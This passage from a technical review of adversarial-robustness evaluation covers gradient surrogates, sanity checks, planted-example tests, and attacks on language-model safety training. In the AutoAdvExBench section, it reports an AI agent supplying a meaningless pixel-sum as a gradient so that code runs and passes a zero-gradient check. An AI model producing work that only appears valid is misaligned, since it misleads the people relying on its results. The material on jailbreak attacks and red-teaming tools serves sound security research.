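| More steps, up to 100 draws per step and a different loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |

The first warning sign was that plain PGD was more effective than AutoAttack, which should be the stronger attack. Replacing CrossMax then made the largest single difference on CIFAR-10. CrossMax selects one layer's score for each class, so the other layers affect the gradient only if they supply one of the subtracted maxima. A plain average passes the gradient through every layer.

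This attack replaces CrossMax with an average on both the forward and backward passes. Replacement on both passes worked badly for thermometer encoding, but it works here because the average and CrossMax combine the same predictions, and the network receives only ordinary inputs. If attacking the altered model works better than attacking the real one, that is also a version of the black-box sign. This sign can appear only if the evaluator builds a similar enough model.

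Zhang and colleagues conclude that perturbations that look meaningful are not a reliable sign of robustness. ME-Net also had gradients that looked meaningful, but it was only slightly robust.

The first report of the attack contained a bug that made the attack look too strong. The attack ran in several stages, and the code measured the perturbation limit from the end of the previous stage instead of from the original image, so the perturbations could grow to ten times the permitted size. The defense's designer found the error. In the corrected version, one program saves the finished images and a separate one checks them against the original data and the real defense. Such a check would be useful in any evaluation, since a wrong limit can make a defense look weaker than it is.

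### Whether AI agents can build useful gradients

Most of this work still requires an expert, which is one reason poor evaluations persist. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can do it instead. The benchmark contains 51 working implementations of published defenses and 24 simplified versions written as teaching exercises. An agent receives the code for a defense and is counted as breaking it if the agent's adversarial images reduce accuracy to less than half its normal level.

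The agents worked in four stages: running the defense, making it differentiable, taking one gradient step to test whether the gradient was useful, and running a full iterative attack. The best agent on real code, based on the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 31 of the 51 defenses running and made 22 differentiable. The single step worked on 13 of those, and the full attack broke 11.

For nine defenses, the software could compute a gradient, but it didn't lead to adversarial examples. In one case, the agent wrapped a non-differentiable operation in a block of code and supplied the sum of the input's pixels as its gradient. The sum is a number, so the code runs and a check for a zero gradient would pass, but the sum is unrelated to the classifier's mistakes. When a gradient was computable but misleading, the agent never found the correct repair. Including the published attack on a defense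 in the agent's instructions didn't significantly help.

Some failures had more ordinary causes. No agent broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, mostly because the agents kept calling functions that don't exist in that version. A perfect score may also be impossible, because no known attack halves the accuracy of the best adversarially trained networks in the collection.

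The later conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports better results. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real implementations and 79% of the exercises, and several agents together broke 37% and 87%. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real implementations, so success on tidy teaching code is weak evidence that an agent can evaluate a newly published defense. A brief search found no scores for models released in 2026, which may well do better.

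## Testing an approximation on cases with a known answer

A gradient that is computable but misleading produces few warning signs, so an evaluator has to look for the problem. The most direct way is to test the surrogate, or the whole attack, on a case with a known answer. That answer can come from an exact gradient, a real step, a brute-force search or an adversarial example that the evaluator planted.

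### Comparing the surrogate with an exact gradient

Wherever part of a defense has a usable derivative, the evaluator can compute both the exact gradient $g$ and the surrogate $s$ for that part, at the same image and with the same random draws. For an attack that takes sign steps, a good measure of agreement is the share of the exact step's gain that the surrogate step keeps (ignoring curvature):

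$$q = \frac{\sum_i g_i\,\mathrm{sign}(s_i)}{\sum_i |g_i|}$$

A surrogate with $q=1$ is as good as the exact gradient, and one with $q=-1$ is exactly reversed. For the gradient $(10,1,1,1,1)$ from the earlier example, the surrogate that gets only the first sign wrong has $q=-6/14\approx-0.43$.

Sitawarin and colleagues also ran complete attacks with each kind of gradient, which showed that the learned replacements for Barrage of Random Transforms were worse than the identity. A complete attack is the better test because errors can cancel or build up over many steps. But the result covers only the differentiable transformations. If a surrogate handles blurs badly, it probably shouldn't be trusted on JPEG compression, where it may fail even if it handles blurs well.

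The evaluator should repeat the comparison at several points during the attack, since the gradients at the original image can be unrepresentative. *A Few Large Shifts*, a paper about detecting adversarial examples, has a good illustration, although it compares two parts of an attack's loss rather than a surrogate and an exact gradient. In *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), the direction that fools the classifier and the direction that lowers one of the detector's scores were almost unrelated on clean images, with a median cosine of −0.03. On images that had already fooled the classifier, the median was −0.76. (The backward pass used BPDA, so a bad surrogate could have caused some of this conflict.)

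### Taking a real step

If no exact gradient exists, the evaluator can take one step along the surrogate, run the real defense, and see whether the loss goes up. Random steps of the same length provide a baseline. For PGD this means comparing

$$\Delta_s = F(x+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(s))-F(x) \qquad\text{with}\qquad \Delta_r = F(x+\alpha r)-F(x)$$

where $F$ is the loss of the whole defense, $\alpha$ is the attack's step size and $r$ is a random pattern of plus and minus ones.

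Suppose a defense takes an image of four pixels, swaps the first with the second and the third with the fourth, and rounds each value to the nearest multiple of 4. The image $(101,103,101,103)$ becomes $(104,100,104,100)$. Raising a single output pixel by one brightness level changes the loss by $0.03$, $-0.01$, $0.02$ or $-0.01$, for the first to fourth pixels in order. The attack moves every pixel by 4 levels per step. The table compares three surrogates for the combined swapping and rounding.

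| Surrogate | Average difference from the real output | Sign step | Real change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 3 levels | $+\,-\,+\,-$ | −0.28 |
| Average of each pair | 2 levels | $+\,+\,+\,+$ | +0.12 |
| Swap, then add 40 levels | 40 levels | $-\,+\,-\,+$ | +0.28 |

The identity's output is very close to the real one, but it gives the worst of the 16 possible sign steps. The last surrogate makes the image far too bright but still gives the best possible step, because the added constant doesn't change its derivatives. Choosing a surrogate by its output, as Tramèr and colleagues describe, is a reasonable way to find candidates, but it can't replace testing the step's direction.

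The step size also matters. With steps of half a level, no pixel would cross a rounding threshold, so all 16 steps would leave the loss unchanged.

A typical random step in this example changes the loss by about 0.15 in either direction, so averaging each pair looks no better than chance. Real images have thousands of pixels, which makes a random step very easy to beat. Suppose the loss is linear on a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, and every value matters equally. A surrogate with just 54% of its signs right then raises the loss by $0.08\times\sqrt{3072}\approx 4.4$ times as much as a typical random step changes it. Even this poor surrogate would beat practically every random direction.

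The random steps also give an upper bound on the gain. If $R$ is their typical (root-mean-square) change in loss and the image has $d$ values, no sign step can increase a linear loss by more than $\sqrt{d}\,R$. Suppose $R=0.002$ on CIFAR-10, so the bound is about 0.11. A surrogate step that gains 0.01 then gains five times as much as a typical random step changes the loss, but only 9% of the bound. This is a reason to try other surrogates, though it doesn't prove that this one is bad, because no step can reach the bound when a few pixels dominate the gradient.

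*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* uses a similar quantity in its theory. It measures a surrogate's shortfall as the gain from one step along the full model's direction minus the gain from one step along the surrogate's direction, both evaluated on the full model.

### A finite-difference check that proves little

*DRIFT* checks its surrogate against real changes in the loss. It uses the identity for BPDA, averages over the defense's randomness, and compares the slope this gradient predicts with a finite difference along 10 random directions per image. It sensibly uses the same random draws for both losses in each pair, so that noise doesn't hide the difference. The mismatch is mostly between 0.001 and 0.01, which *DRIFT* takes as a sign that the gradients are informative.

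However, the slopes themselves are about that small. The surrogate gradient had a median length of 1.67. If the true gradient is about as long and the images have the usual 224 × 224 pixels, the slope along a random direction is typically $1.67/\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx0.004$. A surrogate of zero, which predicts no slope in any direction, would therefore be off by about 0.004 and pass the test.

The probes were also tiny. The largest had a total length of 0.01, which changes each pixel value by less than a hundredth of a brightness level if values run from 0 to 1. Testing a step in the surrogate's direction, at the attack's real step size, would be far more informative. The defense may well have sound gradients, but this check would almost certainly have given the same result if it didn't.

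A finite-step test covers only one step, even when its result is good. An attack that follows the surrogate may still get stuck ten steps later, or the loss may rise without moving the input closer to being misclassified.

### Sweeping the settings until accuracy stops falling

The evaluator can run the full attack repeatedly while varying the surrogate, the number of random draws and the number of steps. If doubling the steps lowers robust accuracy from 40% to 31%, the 40% was too high, and the 31% probably is too.

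An image counts as broken if any of these runs breaks it, as Athalye and colleagues also recommend. It helps to count "no attack" as one of the attacks, so that an image the model already gets wrong counts as an error whatever the attacks do to it. (With a randomized defense, the evaluator should also rerun the model on the finished images to weed out lucky errors.)

When accuracy stops falling, the attack may have found nearly all the adversarial examples that exist, or it may be stuck. In the four-pixel example, the identity's step lowers the loss every time, so an attack that relies on it would show a flat curve however many steps it took. Accuracy can also stay flat as one setting varies but fall when another changes. Standard EOT on the tuned Imagenette defense gained nothing from extra draws, while a different loss and optimizer lowered accuracy by more than 60 points.

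A plateau can mislead even with exact gradients. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks to misclassify planted points and to resist PGD everywhere else. They then attacked the networks with AutoAttack and with PGD using 1,000 restarts and 5,000 steps. For 206 of the 260 planted points, the attacks found neither the planted point nor any other adversarial example for the same image. On two networks where the researchers measured the distance, a planted point was on average less than 0.001 from an input that the network classified correctly, while the perturbation limits were 0.5 and 0.2. The misclassified region is so small that an attack is unlikely to come near it.

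The researchers built these networks to hide their weaknesses and used inputs with at most 75 numbers, so ordinary defenses may rarely behave this way. But the result shows that a flat curve can't be treated as proof.

### Answer keys from provers, other attacks and brute force

For small networks, a formal verifier can compute the exact answer. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) used one to find the smallest perturbation that fools a small digit classifier, and found that a leading attack of the time came within 12% of it. This is an excellent test where feasible, but verifiers also have bugs. Zhou and colleagues built their benchmark to find them, and three well-known verifiers gave false proofs of robustness for images with planted adversarial examples. In two of them, the fault was a shared library's unchecked assumption about pooling layers. *No Soundness in the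 Real World* (2025) reports more false proofs, for networks with planted flaws that depend on the precision or order of the computer's arithmetic operations.

*AttackBench* (2024) scores each attack against the best result from a large collection of attacks, rather than against a prover's result. This works on networks of any size, but the standard is only relative, so an adversarial example that every attack in the collection misses doesn't lower any attack's score.

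Lucas and colleagues used brute force on full-size image classifiers. Nobody can search all 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, so they picked slices of one to six dimensions through the image and tested a grid of points in each. The grids had up to 531,441 points, with 1,001 in a one-dimensional slice and 9 along each dimension of a six-dimensional slice. They also tried an equal number of random points and ran PGD within the same slice. The table gives the percentage of known vulnerable images that each method found, where "known" means that at least one of the methods succeeded.

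| Model | Grid | Random points | PGD, 1 run | PGD, 10 runs | PGD, 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98 | 99 | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 95 | 88 | 63 | 86 | 91 |

A single run of PGD missed 37% of the vulnerable images on k-Winners-Take-All, compared with 8% on the undefended network. This gap is a clear sign of bad gradients, and an evaluator can see it without a better attack.

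With 20 runs, though, PGD found 91%, which might look acceptable even though the defense's gradients are nearly useless. Restarts work well in a small slice because each one is also a random guess. The gap between PGD and the grid grew with the number of dimensions. In six dimensions, 20 runs found only 83%, while the grid found every known case. The grid soon requires too much computation, so the method is least practical in higher dimensions, where it would reveal the most. It also requires a deterministic defense, or one whose random numbers the evaluator can fix.

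### The binarization test

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposes planting an adversarial example in a modified copy of the defense. Most classifiers turn an image $x$ into a list of features $\varphi(x)$, then use a linear last layer to turn the features into class scores. The test replaces only this last layer and keeps everything before it, including any preprocessing or unusual activations.

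For each test image, the evaluator draws many random points inside the perturbation limit (999 in most of the experiments) and one point at a corner of the permitted box, where every pixel has changed by the full $\epsilon$. The evaluator then trains a new linear layer to label the original image and the inner points 0 and the corner point 1. If the layer separates them perfectly, the corner point is an adversarial example within the limit for the new two-class model. Otherwise, the evaluator skips the image.

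The evaluator now runs the defense's original attack on the new model. The attack succeeds on an image if it finds any permitted input with the label 1, planted or not. Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at success on 95% of images. They also rescaled the new layer's scores to match the range of the original ones, since some attacks fail only because scores are very large or very small.

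A test that random guessing can pass is worthless, so the evaluator also tries random points, 400 per image in the experiments, and records how often one of them has the label 1. To make guessing harder, the evaluator can move the new model's threshold towards the planted point. If $b$ is the planted point's score and $m$ is the highest score among the inner points, the threshold is

$$t = m+\kappa\,(b-m)$$

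and the experiments used $\kappa=0.999$.

An idealized case shows roughly how demanding this is. Let the features be the 3,072 pixel values themselves, with weights of equal size whose signs match the planted corner. In units of $\epsilon$ times the weight, the planted point scores 3,072 and the best of 999 inner points scores about 104. With $\kappa=0.5$, an attack that pushes every pixel to its limit needs about 76% of the signs right. With $\kappa=0.9$ it needs 95%, and with $\kappa=0.999$ it can get only one pixel wrong. Real features are not linear in the pixels, so these percentages don't carry over to them, but they show that a mediocre surrogate could pass the test when $\kappa$ is low and a decent attack could fail it when $\kappa$ is high.

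Zimmermann and colleagues therefore suggest starting with the hardest setting and easing it until the attack finds nearly all the planted examples. The attack passes only if it does much better than random guessing at that setting. This gives the designer of a defense some freedom to choose a flattering setting, so a report should include the settings and the success rate of random guessing.

### Which evaluations failed

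Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the evaluations of thirteen published defenses, using 512 CIFAR-10 images and the original attack code. Eleven evaluations failed the test. Six of these covered defenses discussed above: thermometer encoding, k-Winners-Take-All, Mixup Inference, error-correcting codes, the classifier that assigns each class a target point, and the detector based on noise. The other five covered a network with restricted hidden representations, two unusual forms of training, and two more detectors.

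Two of the eleven defenses had not been broken before. One trained its network with guidance from a teacher model, and the attack used to evaluate it scored 0.04 on the test. The low score led the researchers to find a mistake in the evaluation code, which let the network's normalization layers keep changing during the attack. After they froze the layers and raised the number of attack steps from 20 to 75, the attack scored 1.0 and reduced the defense's accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or less.

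The other defense was a detector, so the planted point also had to escape detection. But an attack could pass this test just because the detector rarely flags anything in the new two-class problem. The researchers therefore added an inverted test, in which the attack must find a misclassified image that the detector flags. An attack that doesn't account for the detector should fail at least one of the two tests. The original attack scored 0.26 and 0.63. A new attack that accounted for the detector scored 0.99 and cut the defense's accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

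In both cases a low score led to the discovery of a real fault, which is stronger evidence for the test than the nine failures on defenses already known to be broken. A comparison on the network with restricted representations is also encouraging. Accuracy was 32.32% under the original PGD attack, 8.16% under Auto-PGD, and 0.71% under FAB, an attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation. As the threshold moved towards the planted point, the two weaker attacks scored lower and lower on the test, while FAB kept a perfect score.

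### What passing and failing mean

Two flawed evaluations passed the binarization test. In the evaluation of EMPIR, a mixed-precision ensemble, the attack tried to move each image away from the model's predicted label instead of the correct one. When the model was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The binarization test can't detect this error because its two-class model classifies every unaltered image correctly. Counting "no attack" as one of the attacks would have removed the benefit to the defense. In the other evaluation, random guessing succeeded on more than 75% of images even with 9,999 inner points, so the test was too easy to expose a weak attack.

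Passing is therefore necessary but not sufficient. It shows that the attack can optimize through the defense's features to find an existing adversarial example, but only with two classes and a last layer that the evaluator made up. The real ten-class model's adversarial examples may be harder to find. The test also removes the original last layer, so it can't detect a numerical fault there. And a planted corner is a random pattern, whereas the real model's errors depend on features it learned from photographs, and the same surrogate could work better or worse for those.

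A failed test also needs careful interpretation. The paper's abstract says that the stronger attacks pass the test, but its detailed results include four that broke the real defense and still scored below 0.95. A low score means that the attack misses adversarial examples, but it doesn't measure the error in the reported accuracy. All thirteen original evaluations were flawed, so they can't show whether the test would wrongly fail a sound one.

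The test needs adapting for classifiers without a linear last layer. Zimmermann and colleagues adapted it for two defenses but say this may be impossible for some others, such as classifiers built from generative models.

A brief search found no detailed critique of the test. The closest is a remark by Zhou and colleagues that its planted examples were not designed to stay hidden from strong attacks. That is true, and it suits a test that sound attacks should pass, but it makes a perfect score weak evidence that an attack can find very isolated adversarial examples. The 2024 re-evaluation of *Ensemble everything everywhere* used planted examples as one of its checks, but the practice is far from routine.

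### Test cases for language models

Text consists of discrete tokens (words or parts of words), so attacks on language models face a version of the same problem. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) found that existing automated text attacks rarely made a safety-trained chatbot produce toxic language. This result could mean that the chatbot was robust or that the attacks were weak.

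To find out which, they followed the approach of Lucas and colleagues and built test cases by brute force, searching for inputs that made GPT-2, a small older model, produce a particular unusual but harmless continuation. Each case therefore had at least one known solution. They then checked whether two leading attacks could find any solution of the permitted length. The better attack solved 11.1% of the cases and the other solved 3.1%. When the attacks could change ten times as many tokens, they still solved only 30.6% and 9.5%.

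Carlini and colleagues conclude that the failure of such attacks is not evidence that a model is safe. They also say, fairly, that the attacks were designed for easier tasks. Brute force finds only solutions common enough to turn up in a random search, at a rate of about one in a million here, so these were probably not the hardest cases. Failing on them therefore counts against an attack much more than passing would count in its favor.

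Evaluations of language models have since become broader and more automated. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) chooses among many attacks using a record of what has already failed, and *TROPT* (2026) puts text attacks from different research areas into one framework so that others can reuse and compare them. This should make robustness claims less likely to rest on one badly suited attack. But comparing attacks only shows how strong they are relative to each other, so test cases with known solutions are still useful for finding out whether the whole collection is too weak.

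### An order for the checks

The table below starts with the checks that take the least work. An evaluator who finds a fault should fix it before going on, because the later results depend on the earlier ones.

| Step | Error it catches | Error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Run the attack on the undefended network | Broken attack code, too few steps or queries | Anything that the defense causes |
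| 2. Differentiate every step that allows it, and compare the surrogate with the exact gradient there | Gradients assigned to the wrong pixels, reversed signs | Bad surrogates for the remaining steps, and jumps that exact gradients miss too |
| 3. Take real steps along the surrogate and along random directions, at several points in the attack | A surrogate that lowers the real loss or does no better than chance | A mediocre surrogate, a later dead end, a loss that doesn't track success |
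| 4. Remove the perturbation limit and look for the other warning signs | An attack that is completely stuck | A surrogate that works only over large distances |
| 5. Vary the surrogate, loss, draws, steps and step size, and keep the best result for each image | Badly chosen settings | A fault that all the settings share |
| 6. Run a gradient-free attack that is strong enough to break the undefended network | Misleading gradients of any kind | Adversarial examples that need more queries than the budget allows |
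| 7. Plant adversarial examples and run the final attack on them | An attack that can't get through the defense's features | Wrong target labels, faults in the original last layer, very isolated examples |
| 8. Check the finished images in a separate program, against the original images and the real defense | Perturbations over the limit, errors that happened by chance | Adversarial examples that no attack found |
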